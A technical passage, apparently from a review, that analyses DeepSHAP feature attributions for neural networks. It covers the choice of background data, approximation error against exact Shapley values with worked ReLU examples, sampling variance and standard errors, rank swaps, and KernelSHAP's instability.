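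To choose such groups automatically, Chen and colleagues divided the participants into eight clusters by age and gender and compared each person with the nearest cluster. They argue that this is useful because people cannot change their age or gender to reduce their risk. It may also produce fewer unrealistic hybrid inputs, since the people being mixed are more alike. The older TensorFlow code in SHAP accepts a function that builds a separate background for each explained input, but the user then has to switch off the check on the sum.

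The researchers also ran an ablation test, replacing each older man's features with the average values for older men, in the order the attributions ranked the features. The ranking based on the older-male background changed the predictions more effectively than the ranking based on the general population. This is evidence that the older-male background better explains how older men differ from one another. The test can't show that this background is better in general, because the replacement values also came from older men.

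### Should the question determine the background?

Hentschel argues that analysts should decide what they want to explain before they choose a background, but that they usually take the whole training set, a random part of it or some representative points because these are convenient or typical. Hentschel treats the standard question as why a prediction differs from the model's average prediction. The predictions for a random background have roughly that average, but individual ones may be far above or below it. Hentschel therefore proposes using only real observations whose predictions are close to the average.

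For a model with one output, the procedure starts with the $m$ training observations whose predictions are nearest the average. It then shifts this window up or down until their mean prediction is as close as possible to the target. Existing SHAP software can use the result directly, and the same data and model always produce the same background.

For the model $(x_1-1)^2+x_2$, changing the background changes the attributions even when the average prediction stays the same. With the whole population as background, the average attribution of each feature is zero, because each feature is compared with its own distribution. With Hentschel's background, the averages over a million explained inputs were 0.62 for $x_1$ and −0.56 for $x_2$. The average for $x_2$ is negative because observations with a prediction near 2 tend to have a higher $x_2$ than the population, so a typical input has a low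 $x_2$ by comparison. Given the average prediction over the baselines, efficiency fixes the sum of an input's attributions, but how that sum is divided among the features depends on the other properties of the baselines.

Hentschel's general point is convincing, since a doctor has to choose whether to compare a patient with everyone or with people of the same age, and that choice can't be calculated. The case for one standard background is weaker. If most patients have a risk near 2% and a few near 80%, the average might be 10%, and the few patients close to 10% could be an odd group to compare anyone with. Hentschel acknowledges that observations near the average may be scarce and recommends reporting how far the selected background is from the target. The method also doesn't prevent unrealistic hybrid inputs.

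### A different question or a different draw

Two explanations of the same prediction can differ because someone chose a different background or because a random draw produced one, and a reader cannot tell which from the attributions alone.

In the four-baseline example, suppose that $x_1$ is 1 for smokers and 0 for non-smokers, so the explained input (1, 1) is a smoker. The average attributions to $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 1.667 and 0.333 against the two non-smokers, (0, 0) and (0, 1), and 0 and 0.5 against the two smokers, (1, 0) and (1, 1). The difference is informative to an analyst who chose these groups in order to compare the input with each. But an analyst who draws two baselines at random to estimate the attributions against all four, which are 0.833 and 0.417, can get either pair by chance, and both give poor estimates.

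A larger random background reduces sampling variation, but not the differences that come from deliberately choosing a different background. With enough baselines, two random draws from the whole population give nearly the same attributions. An explanation that uses older men as the background still differs from one that uses everyone, even if both backgrounds contain every eligible person in the data.

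Hentschel measured sampling variation separately, on a network that recognizes handwritten digits, by keeping the network and the explained images fixed and redrawing the background of 100 training images 1,000 times. The attributions typically changed by about 10% of their usual size. On average, two draws shared 92% of their ten most important pixels, and their rankings of all pixels had a correlation of 0.96, where 1 means the same order. Replacing the random images with a single black one made the attributions about 54% larger on average, a difference that more random draws would not remove. Hentschel used KernelSHAP, a regression-based estimator that works with any model, so these figures show how the background affects Shapley estimates but not exactly how much DeepSHAP varies.

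Part of the variation comes from the average prediction, which shifts with each background sample and changes the total that the attributions must add up to. Hentschel removed this part in the model with the squared term by generating random backgrounds whose average prediction was always 2. Relative to the typical size of each attribution, the variation fell from 13% to 6% for $x_1$ but only from 13% to 11% for $x_2$, so backgrounds with the same average prediction can still give different attributions.

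Hentschel's own background does not vary between draws because nothing in it is random once the data and the model are fixed. The same is true of any fixed background, including the first 100 training examples, which the SHAP notebook uses. Repeatability is little evidence that those 100 examples represent the training data well, and fixing a random seed has the same limitation. Yin and colleagues report a single run with fixed seeds, so others can reproduce their attributions, but a different sample of 200 records could have given different ones.

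## How far DeepSHAP is from exact Shapley values

Fixing the background removes sampling variation but not the approximation error. This error depends on the network and the inputs, and is sometimes zero.

### When DeepSHAP is exact

DeepSHAP gives exact Shapley values for any linear model. Chen and colleagues prove this for a chain of linear layers with weight matrices $B^1,\dots,B^k$. Each feature's multiplier is its entry in the product $B^k\cdots B^2B^1$, which is also its weight in the single linear model equivalent to the chain. The proof does not account for hidden units whose input does not change. The paper sets the ratio for these units to 0, which can give wrong attributions even in a linear network. SHAP and Captum avoid this problem by using a linear layer's weights directly.

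Exact Shapley values are easy to get on linear models. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values* (Ancona, Öztireli and Gross, 2019) shows that three other methods also produce them when the baseline is zero. Gradient × input multiplies the gradient by the input. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input. Occlusion sets one feature at a time to zero and records the change in output.

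DeepSHAP is also exact when only one feature differs from the baseline. Both DeepSHAP and the Shapley formula assign zero to unchanged features, and their attributions must sum to the change in output, so the remaining feature gets the whole change. For the same reason, DeepSHAP is exact for networks that add up separate functions of single features, even if those functions are nonlinear. Neither case is common with continuous measurements such as blood pressure, because nearly every feature differs from the baseline and most networks combine features.

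The last case depends on the linear pieces of each unit, such as the two pieces of a ReLU on either side of zero. If every unit stays on one piece for all coalitions, the network acts as a linear function on all the hybrid inputs, and DeepSHAP is exact. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) describes the same behavior in matrix form, writing DeepLIFT's attributions as $M(x-x_0)$, where $x_0$ is the baseline and the matrix $M$ stays constant until some unit changes its regime.

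DeepSHAP can differ from the exact Shapley values even when the explained input and the baseline lie on the same linear piece. For example, suppose the model is $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2+1)$ and both features rise from 0 to 3. The ReLU's input is 1 at both ends, and because it doesn't change, DeepSHAP uses the gradient and gives 3 and −3. The exact values also account for the case where only $x_2$ has risen, in which the ReLU's input is −2 and its output is 0, so they are 2 and −2. If both features rise to 101 instead, DeepSHAP gives 101 and −101 while the exact values are 51 and −51, so the error can grow without limit even when the prediction doesn't change.

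### What happens between the end points

The rescale rule uses a unit's input at only two points, the baseline and the explained input, and in effect assumes that the unit follows a straight line between them for every coalition. *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components* (2019), the workshop version of Chen and colleagues' paper, describes the rule as computing the exact Shapley value of the hidden unit and then passing that value back linearly to the unit's inputs. The error comes from passing the value back linearly.

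For the example network $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1+x_2-1)$, with the explained input (1, 1) and the baseline (0, 0), the line differs from the network at both intermediate coalitions:

| Features present | Weighted sum | Actual output | Output on the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ only | 1 | 1 | 4/3 |
| $x_2$ only | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Both | 2 | 2 | 2 |

With two features, we can write the Shapley value of the first as

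$$\phi_1=\tfrac12\bigl[v(\{1,2\})-v(\varnothing)\bigr]+\tfrac12\bigl[v(\{1\})-v(\{2\})\bigr].$$

With two features, a feature's exact Shapley value is half the total change in output plus half the difference between the change it produces alone and the change the other produces alone. DeepSHAP's linear approximation always matches the total change, so any error must come from the second term. Here the total change is 2 and the actual difference is 1, but the linear approximation gives a difference of 2/3. The exact values are therefore 1.5 and 0.5, while DeepSHAP gives 1.333 and 0.667.

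Averaged over the four baselines from the previous section, the exact values are 0.875 and 0.375, and DeepSHAP gives 0.833 and 0.417. The error falls from 0.167 to 0.042 because the input differs from each of the other three baselines in at most one feature, so DeepSHAP is exact for those three. Both pairs add up to 1.25, as efficiency requires.

The approximation error can also change which feature ranks first. For the network that computes the smaller of two numbers with a ReLU, DeepSHAP gave attributions of 0 and 3 at the input (5, 3), where the exact values are 1.5 each. Adding $0.1x_1$ to the network's output raises the attribution of $x_1$ by 0.5 under both methods. DeepSHAP then gives 0.5 and 3, while the exact values are 2 and 1.5. If this were a credit model, a lender who used DeepSHAP to report the main reason for a decision would name the wrong feature.

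In a deeper network, the errors of many units can add up or partly cancel. In *Energy-Based Model for Accurate Estimation of Shapley Values in Feature Attribution*, Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) criticize Shapley estimators in general for lacking rigorous error bounds, and they list both the 2017 and 2022 versions of DeepSHAP as biased. A better local rule could reduce the error but probably not remove it. The hardness result of Marzouk and colleagues implies that, if P ≠ NP, no fast method is exact for every network with sigmoid units.

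In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) speculate that Shapley values could contain artifacts from unrealistic hybrid inputs, which mix features of the explained input and a baseline. DeepSHAP may avoid some of these artifacts because it runs the network only on the explained input and the baselines. However, its attributions are the Shapley values of a network in which straight lines replace the nonlinear units, so they still depend on an output for every hybrid input. That output comes from the modified network instead of the original.

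### Two ways of writing the same function

DeepSHAP's result also depends on how a network computes its function. Sundararajan and colleagues give two networks that return the same output for every input:

$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)-1-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\bigr),$$
$$g=\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\bigr).$$

When $x_1$ is at least 1, both outer ReLUs receive the same number. When it is smaller, both networks return 0.

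For the input (3, 1) and a baseline of (0, 0), the output rises from 0 to 1. In $f$, the input to the outer ReLU goes from −1 to 1, which gives a multiplier of ½. The inner ReLUs have multipliers of 1, so the attributions are 1.5 and −0.5. In $g$, the input to the outer ReLU goes from 0 to 1, so its multiplier is 1. The input to the inner unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-1)$ goes from −1 to 2 and its output goes from 0 to 2, so its multiplier is 2/3. The attributions are 2 and −1.

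The exact Shapley values are 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks, since they depend only on the outputs. Both networks output 2 with $x_1$ alone, 0 with $x_2$ alone, and 1 with both. DeepSHAP gets $f$ right by luck. Its straight-line approximation of the outer ReLU gives 1.5 instead of 2 with $x_1$ alone and −0.5 instead of 0 with $x_2$ alone. Both are too low by 0.5, so the errors cancel in the difference. The RevealCancel rule is exact for both networks.

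Ordinary gradients don't have this problem, because their chain rule gives the same answer however we divide a function into steps. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that the chain rule fails for ratios of finite changes, but the formula they print for this is misleading. Its terms cancel, so the two sides are equal for a chain of functions with one input each. The rule can fail when a unit has several inputs and the method has to divide credit among them. Ancona and colleagues say more directly that the chain rule does not hold for Shapley values in general.

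Sundararajan and colleagues worry that training can end at either of two equivalent sets of weights, depending on the random starting point, so two networks with identical predictions would get different explanations. They propose integrated gradients as a remedy because its explanations depend only on the function the network computes.

But a method can have this property and still differ from the Shapley value. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with the input (1, 3) and a baseline of zeros, integrated gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, while the Shapley values are ½ each. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective". The rescale rule, applied to the ReLU version of this function, also gives all the credit to $x_1$.

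### Error measured against exact values

To test their own method, Deep Approximate Shapley Propagation (DASP), Ancona and colleagues measured how close several fast methods come to Shapley values on trained networks. DASP accounts for the intermediate coalitions without running the network on each one.

DASP uses the fact that a feature's Shapley value is its average marginal contribution over all coalition sizes $k$ from 0 to $N-1$. For a random coalition of size $k$ and a zero baseline, it treats the weighted sum entering hidden unit $j$ as a normal random variable with mean $k\mu_j$ and variance $\frac{k(N-k)}{N-1}\sigma_j^2$, where $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j^2$ are the mean and variance of the products $x_iw_{ij}$ over the features. It then passes means and variances, instead of single numbers, through the remaining layers. Doing this with and without a feature gives that feature's expected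 contribution at size $k$, and averaging over sizes gives its estimated Shapley value. Using every size takes on the order of $N^2$ network evaluations, though a few evenly spaced sizes are often enough. DASP is biased too, because it treats the units within a layer as independent although they share inputs.

The researchers ran three tests. The first used a fully connected network that predicts the severity of Parkinson's disease from 18 features. They computed exact Shapley values for 100 patient records, which took 262,144 evaluations per record. The second used a convolutional network on 200-letter DNA sequences, and the third used one on 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. They could not feasibly compute exact values in the second and third tests, so they sampled until the estimates stabilized. This took about 800,000 iterations for each of 50 sequences, and 6 million evaluations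 over about four hours for 50 digit images.

Ancona and colleagues scored each method by its root mean squared error and by how well its ranking of the features matched the reference. DASP came closer to the reference than the rescale rule and the other backward-pass methods on all three tasks. On the DNA task, the best backward-pass result came from the mixture of the rescale and RevealCancel rules that DeepLIFT's developers had recommended. They describe backward-pass methods as "fast but coarse" approximations. The main paper plots the errors but doesn't give them as numbers, so it provides no typical percentage error for DeepSHAP.

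They also did not run DeepSHAP separately, because they considered it equivalent to the rescale rule with a zero baseline. This holds for a single pass, but not when DeepSHAP averages over a random background. Errors can partly cancel in the average, so that version may do better than this comparison suggests. The zero baseline also suited DASP, which needs one. Still, the Parkinson's test has the right design for this question because it compares the rescale rule with values that contain no estimation error.

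Chen, Covert and colleagues conclude in their survey that DeepLIFT's estimates are more biased than those of DASP or of ShapNets, the method of *Shapley Explanation Networks* (2021). In a ShapNet, each hidden unit takes only a few inputs, typically two to four, so exact Shapley values for every unit are quick to compute. The resulting values for the whole network are exact if it has one hidden layer and approximate if it has more. But developers have to build the network this way from the start, and the restriction reduces predictive accuracy to some extent. DeepSHAP works with many more kinds of layer than DASP or ShapNets.

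Recent benchmarks against exact Shapley values have mostly tested methods that sample coalitions. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025) reports results for neural networks with fewer than 30 features, allowing 40 evaluations per feature. One of its estimators, LinearMSR, had an average squared error of 0.00073 relative to the squared size of the exact values, or an error of about 2.7%. At 40 evaluations per feature, a network with 20 features needs 800 evaluations per baseline, or 80,000 for a background of 100 baselines. DeepSHAP needs about 200 runs of the network for the same background, but there is no comparable figure for its error.

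Boetius and colleagues used their exact algorithm to test estimators on larger problems. They increased KernelSHAP's sample size until the graphics card's memory was full, and repeated each estimate 100 times to see how much it varied. On a mushroom dataset, the 100 repeats at the largest sample size took 346 seconds. The exact algorithm took 25 seconds, and KernelSHAP never matched its accuracy. They mention DeepSHAP as an estimator but leave it out of their main comparisons. Researchers could now use the exact algorithm to measure DeepSHAP's error on many tabular networks with up to about 25 features.

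A comparison of DeepSHAP with exact Shapley values would have to use interventional Shapley values. Lu and colleagues try to estimate conditional Shapley values, which DeepSHAP is not designed to estimate. Any gap between DeepSHAP's results and conditional values would reflect both its approximation error and the difference between the two definitions.

### Tests that delete features

Much of the evidence in DeepSHAP's favor comes instead from deletion tests (the ablation tests described earlier). In *CXPlain* (2019), Schwab and Karlen ran these tests on 100 images of handwritten digits, masking the top 10% of pixels, and on 100 photographs, masking the top 30%. In their summary table, they rate DeepSHAP's accuracy as "high", where accuracy means success at finding influential pixels. The tests did not involve exact Shapley values.

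Chen and colleagues ran deletion tests on chains of models, which their 2022 version of DeepSHAP can explain. One chain fed features from a convolutional network into an ensemble of decision trees that recognizes handwritten zeros. They compared DeepSHAP with KernelSHAP, with IME, which averages over random orders and is correct on average, and with LIME, which fits a simple model around the explained input. All four methods used 100 baselines, and the other three also used 100,000 samples each. For each of 20 random sets of five images, they explained the images and deleted the top 10% of positive or negative pixels. DeepSHAP did better than KernelSHAP and LIME and about as well as IME.

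A second test used a simulated loan system, in which a bank's model takes in a fraud score and a credit score from two other models. DeepSHAP again performed close to the best methods when the researchers deleted the five most important of 22 features. In a third test, on survey data about mortality, the researchers explained the error of a tree ensemble instead of its prediction. DeepSHAP was competitive at finding features that increased the error and best at finding those that reduced it. This result has little bearing on deep networks, because the researchers used an exact algorithm for the trees and applied the rescale rule only to the final calculation of the error.

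A deletion test can only detect an approximation error that changes the order of the features. For $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1+x_2-1)$ with a baseline of zeros, DeepSHAP and the exact values both rank $x_1$ first, so they get identical scores despite the error of 0.167. The test would detect the error in the modified minimum network, where DeepSHAP reverses the order. Setting $x_1$ to zero lowers the output from 3.5 to 0, while setting $x_2$, which DeepSHAP ranks first, to zero lowers it only to 0.5.

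On the digit images, KernelSHAP scored below DeepSHAP, even though KernelSHAP approaches the exact values as its sample grows. Its 100,000 samples were probably too few for 784 pixels. Ancona and colleagues also found that KernelSHAP did worse than plain sampling on digits. DeepSHAP scored similarly to IME, which is more encouraging because IME has no systematic error, but methods with similar scores on a deletion test can still give different attributions.

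Chen and colleagues also cite a finding that many fast backward-pass methods give explanations that do not depend on the weights of a network's later layers. DeepLIFT is an exception, so it avoids this serious fault, but a method that uses every layer can still divide credit wrongly among the inputs.

### Speed in exchange for bias

Chen and colleagues accept that DeepSHAP is biased but defend it because the bias makes it "drastically faster". In their tests, DeepSHAP was about ten times faster than the competing methods on the digits and about a hundred times faster on the mortality data. On the loan system, it was several orders of magnitude faster than KernelSHAP and IME. They add that DASP, ShapNets and other estimators also gain speed by introducing bias.

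The defence is reasonable, because an unbiased estimate can still be far from the truth if it uses few samples. In the example network with a baseline of zeros, $x_1$ adds 1 to the output if it arrives first and 2 if it arrives second. Its Shapley value is the average, 1.5, so an estimate from one random order is always off by 0.5. The typical error falls with the square root of the number of orders, so matching DeepSHAP's error of 0.167 takes nine orders. With more than nine, sampling is more accurate and keeps improving, while DeepSHAP's error stays the same. For a large network, finding the number of orders at which sampling overtakes DeepSHAP requires a reference to compare with. If computing power is limited and there are thousands of inputs to explain, DeepSHAP may well be the better choice.

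Chen and colleagues advise against relying on DeepSHAP for high-stakes decisions. They suggest instead running a method with guarantees until it converges, or using a model that people can understand directly. They recommend DeepSHAP for debugging models and for finding scientific leads to study more closely, especially when the network or the number of features is very large.

This advice is hard to reconcile with their own loan example, since lending is a high-stakes use and the law often requires lenders to give reasons. Chen and colleagues reply that the alternatives are not feasible when several companies own parts of the system and won't share their models. DeepSHAP lets each company pass attributions back through its own part. That is a good reason to prefer DeepSHAP to no explanation, but it doesn't make the attributions more accurate, and an applicant could still receive the wrong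 main reason. A lender that controls the whole system has a better option in tree ensembles, which the survey by Chen, Covert and colleagues suggests for tabular data because they predict well and an algorithm can compute their interventional Shapley values exactly.

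## Why repeated runs give different explanations

Given the same network, input and background, DeepSHAP returns the same attributions every time, apart from rounding. SHAP's older TensorFlow code, for example, draws no random numbers when it computes attributions. Two runs on the same network and input differ because they use different backgrounds. A script that picks 100 training records at random without fixing the seed draws a new background each time it runs. Retraining also changes the explanations, because it produces a different network.

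### KernelSHAP has a second source of randomness

Several studies of unstable explanations used KernelSHAP, whose results can change even when the background stays the same. KernelSHAP finds Shapley values by regression. Each coalition is one data point, and the program looks for one number per feature, such that the numbers of the present features add up as closely as possible to the coalition's payoff. If each coalition $S$ of the $N$ features has the weight

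$$\frac{N-1}{\binom{N}{|S|}\,|S|\,(N-|S|)},$$

the best-fitting numbers are exactly the Shapley values. The weight is infinite for the empty and the full coalition, which forces the fit to match both and so guarantees efficiency.

An exact fit needs all $2^N$ coalitions of the $N$ features. According to SHAP's documentation, KernelSHAP makes up to $2N+2{,}048$ evaluations per prediction by default, enough to cover every coalition of up to 11 features. With more features, it has to choose some coalitions at random.

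Kelodjou, Rozé and colleagues, in *Shaping Up SHAP*, trace KernelSHAP's instability to this choice. They sort coalitions into layers. The first layer holds the coalitions with one feature present or one absent, the second those with two present or two absent, and so on. With 15 features and a budget of 1,200 coalitions, KernelSHAP takes all 30 from the first layer and all 210 from the second, then draws the other 960 at random from the remaining five layers. In their example with dry bean measurements, three runs with identical settings did not all pick the same four features. A budget that covers only complete layers, such as 30 or 240 here, removes the randomness. With either of those budgets, the result is repeatable but still approximate, since it uses at most 240 of 32,768 coalitions.

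The error from sampling coalitions shrinks as the sample grows. In *Improving KernelSHAP*, Covert and Lee (2020) proved that the variance of a modified version of KernelSHAP is inversely proportional to the number of coalitions sampled, and they found the same pattern in the original. When they explained one census income prediction 250 times, nearly all of the error was variance rather than bias. Pairing each sampled coalition with its complement cut the number of samples needed by a factor of nine on average.

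DeepSHAP does not sample coalitions, so repeating it with different background samples shows how much its explanations vary with the sample, but not its approximation error. Measurements of KernelSHAP's instability therefore apply only loosely to DeepSHAP, unless the KernelSHAP runs covered every coalition.

### The standard error of an attribution

Write $a_i^{(j)}$ for the single-baseline attribution of feature $i$ against the $j$-th baseline. DeepSHAP's result $\hat\phi_i$ is the average of $m$ of these. If the baselines are independent draws, the single-baseline attributions are independent as well, because each one depends only on its own baseline. The variance of a sum of independent quantities is the sum of their variances. With $s_i$ for the standard deviation of feature $i$'s attribution from one baseline to another,

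$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\phi_i)=\frac{1}{m^2}\cdot m\,s_i^2=\frac{s_i^2}{m},$$

so the standard error, the typical distance between one run's attribution and the average over all possible runs, is $s_i/\sqrt m$. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, reach the same formula for exact Shapley values. They point out that it needs no extra runs, since the spread of the attributions within one background gives an estimate of $s_i$.

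People usually draw backgrounds without replacement, so that no training record appears twice. For $m$ baselines drawn from $n$ training records, this multiplies the standard error by $\sqrt{(n-m)/(n-1)}$. The factor is close to 1 for 100 baselines out of 50,000, about 0.7 for 100 out of 200, and 0 when the background is the whole training set.

With $N$ baselines, the variance of DeepSHAP's estimates falls as $1/N$ and their standard error falls as $1/\sqrt N$. SHAP's documentation for DeepExplainer mistakenly gives $1/\sqrt N$ as the rate for the variance. Going from 100 to 1,000 baselines takes ten times the computation, divides the standard error by about 3.2 and divides the variance by ten. *An empirical study of the effect of background data size* found roughly this fall in variance on hospital data.

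The example network $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1+x_2-1)$ shows how large these errors can be. Suppose each baseline is drawn at random, with replacement, from the four used earlier: (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). For these baselines, DeepSHAP gives $x_1$ attributions of 4/3, 0, 2 and 0, which have average 0.833 and variance 0.75. It gives $x_2$ attributions of 2/3, 1, 0 and 0, which have average 0.417 and variance 0.1875. With 100 baselines, the standard errors are $\sqrt{0.75/100}=0.087$ and $\sqrt{0.1875/100}=0.043$, each about 10% of the corresponding average attribution.

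An exact method would have the same problem. The exact single-baseline Shapley values of $x_1$ are 1.5, 0, 2 and 0, and their variance is 0.797, slightly more than DeepSHAP's.

According to the documentation, 100 baselines give a "good estimate" of the expected values and 1,000 a "very good" one. How well they estimate an attribution depends on $s_i$, which no general rule can give. Merrick and Taly explain a decision-tree model's prediction that people will rent 210 bicycles in a certain hour. With 100 random baselines, the hour of the day got an attribution of −10 rentals with a standard error of about 13, so 100 baselines were too few to tell whether the hour raised or lowered the prediction. With the full data as baselines, the attribution was 3 rentals.

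### Why the errors of different features are linked

Every feature's attribution uses the same baselines, so an unusual draw affects all of them at once. In the example network, the baseline (0, 1) gives $x_1$ a high attribution of 2 and $x_2$ an attribution of 0, while (1, 0) gives $x_1$ 0 and $x_2$ its highest attribution, 1. A background with too many copies of (0, 1) therefore overstates $x_1$'s attribution and understates $x_2$'s. The two features' single-baseline attributions have a covariance of −0.125 and a correlation of −1/3.

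Efficiency ties these errors to the average background prediction. Against any one baseline, the attributions add up to the prediction minus the network's output on that baseline. The prediction is constant, so the variance of the sum has to equal the variance of the output. For the example network, the variance of the sum is

$$0.75+0.1875+2(-0.125)=0.6875,$$

and the outputs on the four baselines, 0, 1, 0 and 2, also have a variance of 0.6875. With 100 baselines, the average background prediction has a standard error of 0.083.

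SHAP stores this average as the explainer's expected value. Each run uses its own average, so the check on the sum passes in every run.

### When two features swap places

Many readers look only at which feature comes first. The order of two features depends on the difference between their attributions. In the example network, this difference averages 0.833 − 0.417 = 0.417, and its variance for a single draw is

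$$0.75+0.1875-2(-0.125)=1.1875.$$

The negative covariance now increases the variance of the difference, because a draw that lowers one attribution tends to raise the other. With 10 baselines, the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{1.1875/10}=0.345$, so the average difference is only 1.21 standard errors above zero. If the errors follow a normal distribution, $x_2$ ranks above $x_1$ in about 11% of runs, compared with about 9% if there were no covariance.

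| Baselines | Standard error of $x_1$ | Standard error of $x_2$ | Chance that $x_2$ ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.274 | 0.137 | 11% |
| 100 | 0.087 | 0.043 | under 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 0.027 | 0.014 | practically zero |

The normal approximation works well even for 10 baselines. Counting all $4^{10}$ possible sequences of draws gives an exact figure of 10.5%, plus 1.9% in which the two features tie. Two people who each drew 10 baselines would disagree about the leading feature about one time in five.

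At 100 baselines, swaps almost disappear because the gap between these two features is large. If the gap were ten times smaller and the variances stayed the same, it would take 100 times as many baselines to make swaps equally rare. A background size that is large enough for one dataset can therefore be too small for another.

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) saw such a contrast in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, using KernelSHAP with 100 baselines. One of their networks uses ten features to predict whether a borrower will fall seriously behind on payments. Two runs put different features first in 42.9% of comparisons. Each run could use 1,024 coalitions, enough to cover every coalition of ten features, so the redrawn background should explain nearly all of this variation. For a network of the same type trained on German credit data, the top feature differed in 4.4% of comparisons, even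 though KernelSHAP also had to sample coalitions there. The attributions themselves changed little on both datasets. The researchers think many features have attributions so close that small changes can reorder them.

### Why weak features look stronger than they are

To rank features for a whole model, people usually average the absolute attributions over many explained inputs. Taking absolute values prevents positive and negative attributions from cancelling, but it also prevents sampling errors from cancelling. If a feature's true attribution is 0 and its errors are roughly normal, its absolute attribution averages

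$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\cdot\frac{s_i}{\sqrt m}\approx 0.8\,\frac{s_i}{\sqrt m}.$$

A strong feature gains almost nothing this way. Its attribution keeps the same sign in nearly every run, so errors in both directions still cancel out.

This can put features in the wrong order on average. Suppose feature A has an attribution of 0.05 for every explained input, and this hardly varies between baselines. Feature B has a true attribution of 0, but its single-baseline attributions have a standard deviation of 1. With 100 baselines, B's absolute attribution averages 0.08, so B ranks above A. With 400, that average falls to 0.04, and A ranks above B.

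The bicycle model shows the same effect in a single explanation. With the full data as baselines, the hour and whether the day was a working day had attributions of 3 and 1, well below humidity's 7. With 100 baselines, their absolute attributions were 10 and 8. The hour's attribution is especially prone to this variation because its attributions against individual baselines are large but have mixed signs. The hour had the largest absolute attribution of the five features against more than 60% of the baselines, but its average attribution was close to zero.

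Explaining more inputs does not solve the problem if they all share one background. In a linear model where feature $i$ has weight $\beta_i$, if the background average of that feature is too high by $\delta$, its attribution is wrong by $-\beta_i\delta$ for every explained input. In a nonlinear network the error differs between inputs, but part of it is usually common to inputs that share baselines.

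### Where more baselines stop helping

Sampling variation shrinks as the background grows, while the approximation error stays about the same. In the example network, the approximation error of $x_1$ over the four baselines is 0.042, or exactly 1/24. The standard error equals it when

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.75}{m}}=\frac1{24},\qquad\text{so}\qquad m=0.75\times 576=432.$$

With more than 432 baselines, the approximation error of $x_1$ is larger than its standard error. For $x_2$, which has the same approximation error but a quarter of the variance, this happens with more than 108 baselines.

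With $m$ baselines, the fixed bias and the sampling error combine to give a typical total error of $\sqrt{(1/24)^2+0.75/m}$. For $x_1$, this is 0.096 with 100 baselines, 0.050 with 1,000 and 0.043 with 10,000. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 baselines takes ten times the computation but reduces the error by only about a seventh. With more baselines, repeated runs would agree more closely on a value that is still slightly too low.

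The crossover at 432 is specific to this small network. Finding the crossover for a trained network would require exact Shapley values or close estimates of them, which would leave little need for DeepSHAP. A user can estimate the standard error from one run and learn that sampling variation is small, without learning whether the approximation error is even smaller.

### A general theory of random payoffs

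Heese, Mücke and colleagues (2023), in *Shapley Values with Uncertain Value Functions*, start from a broader problem. They suppose that a coalition's payoff is itself random, for example because computing it involves training a model from a random starting point. The payoff becomes $v(S)+\nu(S)$, where $\nu(S)$ is the noise. When feature $i$ joins $S$, its marginal contribution contains the noise $\nu(S\cup\{i\})-\nu(S)$. They define the uncertain Shapley value $\tilde\phi_i$ as the average marginal contribution over both the coalitions and the noise, which gives

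$$\tilde\phi_i=\phi_i+\Gamma_i,\qquad \Gamma_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}w(S)\,\bigl(E[\nu(S\cup\{i\})]-E[\nu(S)]\bigr),$$

where $w(S)$ is the usual Shapley weight and $E$ denotes an average over the noise. If the noise has the same mean for every coalition, the shift $\Gamma_i$ is zero. Otherwise, $\tilde\phi_i$ is the ordinary Shapley value of a modified game, in which each coalition earns an extra amount equal to the sum of its members' shifts. The four properties, including efficiency, therefore hold for the modified game.

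A randomly drawn background adds noise with a mean of zero to each coalition's payoff, because the payoff averaged over all possible draws equals the payoff on the full population of baselines.

The approximation error fits the formula as a shift. Against the baseline (0, 0), DeepSHAP's straight-line version of the example network is too high by 1/3 when only $x_1$ is included and by 2/3 when only $x_2$ is included. Treating these differences as the noise gives $\Gamma_1=\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac13-\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac23=-\tfrac16$, which equals DeepSHAP's error for $x_1$ on that baseline. Heese and colleagues intended their definition to cover systematic errors as well as random ones, and it covers this one.

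Their second result is a formula for variance:

$$\tilde\sigma_i^2=\sigma_i^2+\sigma_{\Gamma_i}^2+\xi_i.$$

The variance of a single marginal contribution to a randomly chosen coalition is the sum of three terms. The first is the variance of the noiseless marginal contributions across coalitions, and the second is the variance of the noise in a marginal contribution. The third is twice the covariance between the noiseless contributions and the mean noise, and it is zero if the mean noise is the same for every coalition.

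To illustrate the formula, Heese and colleagues fitted a linear regression to 10,000 artificial data points with 12 features. The payoff of a coalition was the model's $R^2$, the share of the target's variation that it predicts, with all absent features set to zero. They added Bernoulli noise, which raised a payoff by 0.05 with a probability of 0.33, and Gaussian noise with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.01. The noise did not depend on the coalition, so it did not shift the Shapley values, which ranged from about 0 to 0.235.

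Most of the variance came from the noise, which added 0.0011 in the Bernoulli case and 0.0002 in the Gaussian case, while the noiseless variances ranged from about $2\times10^{-10}$ to $5\times10^{-5}$. Heese and colleagues conclude that the noise mostly determines how many samples an accurate estimate needs. This conclusion depends on how much noise they added. The Gaussian noise added only about four times the largest noiseless variance of any feature, and with a standard deviation of 0.001 it would have added much less than that variance.

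### How well the theory fits DeepSHAP

The variance formula does not carry over directly to DeepSHAP. Its first term measures the effect of choosing a coalition at random, which DeepSHAP never does. Its noise term adds the variances of the noise in $v(S\cup\{i\})$ and $v(S)$, because Heese and colleagues treat the two as independent. That suits their experiment, where each payoff gets fresh noise. But with a background sample, the same baselines fill in the absent features in both payoffs, so part of the noise cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

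The four baselines of the example network show how much. The table gives the network's actual output for every coalition:

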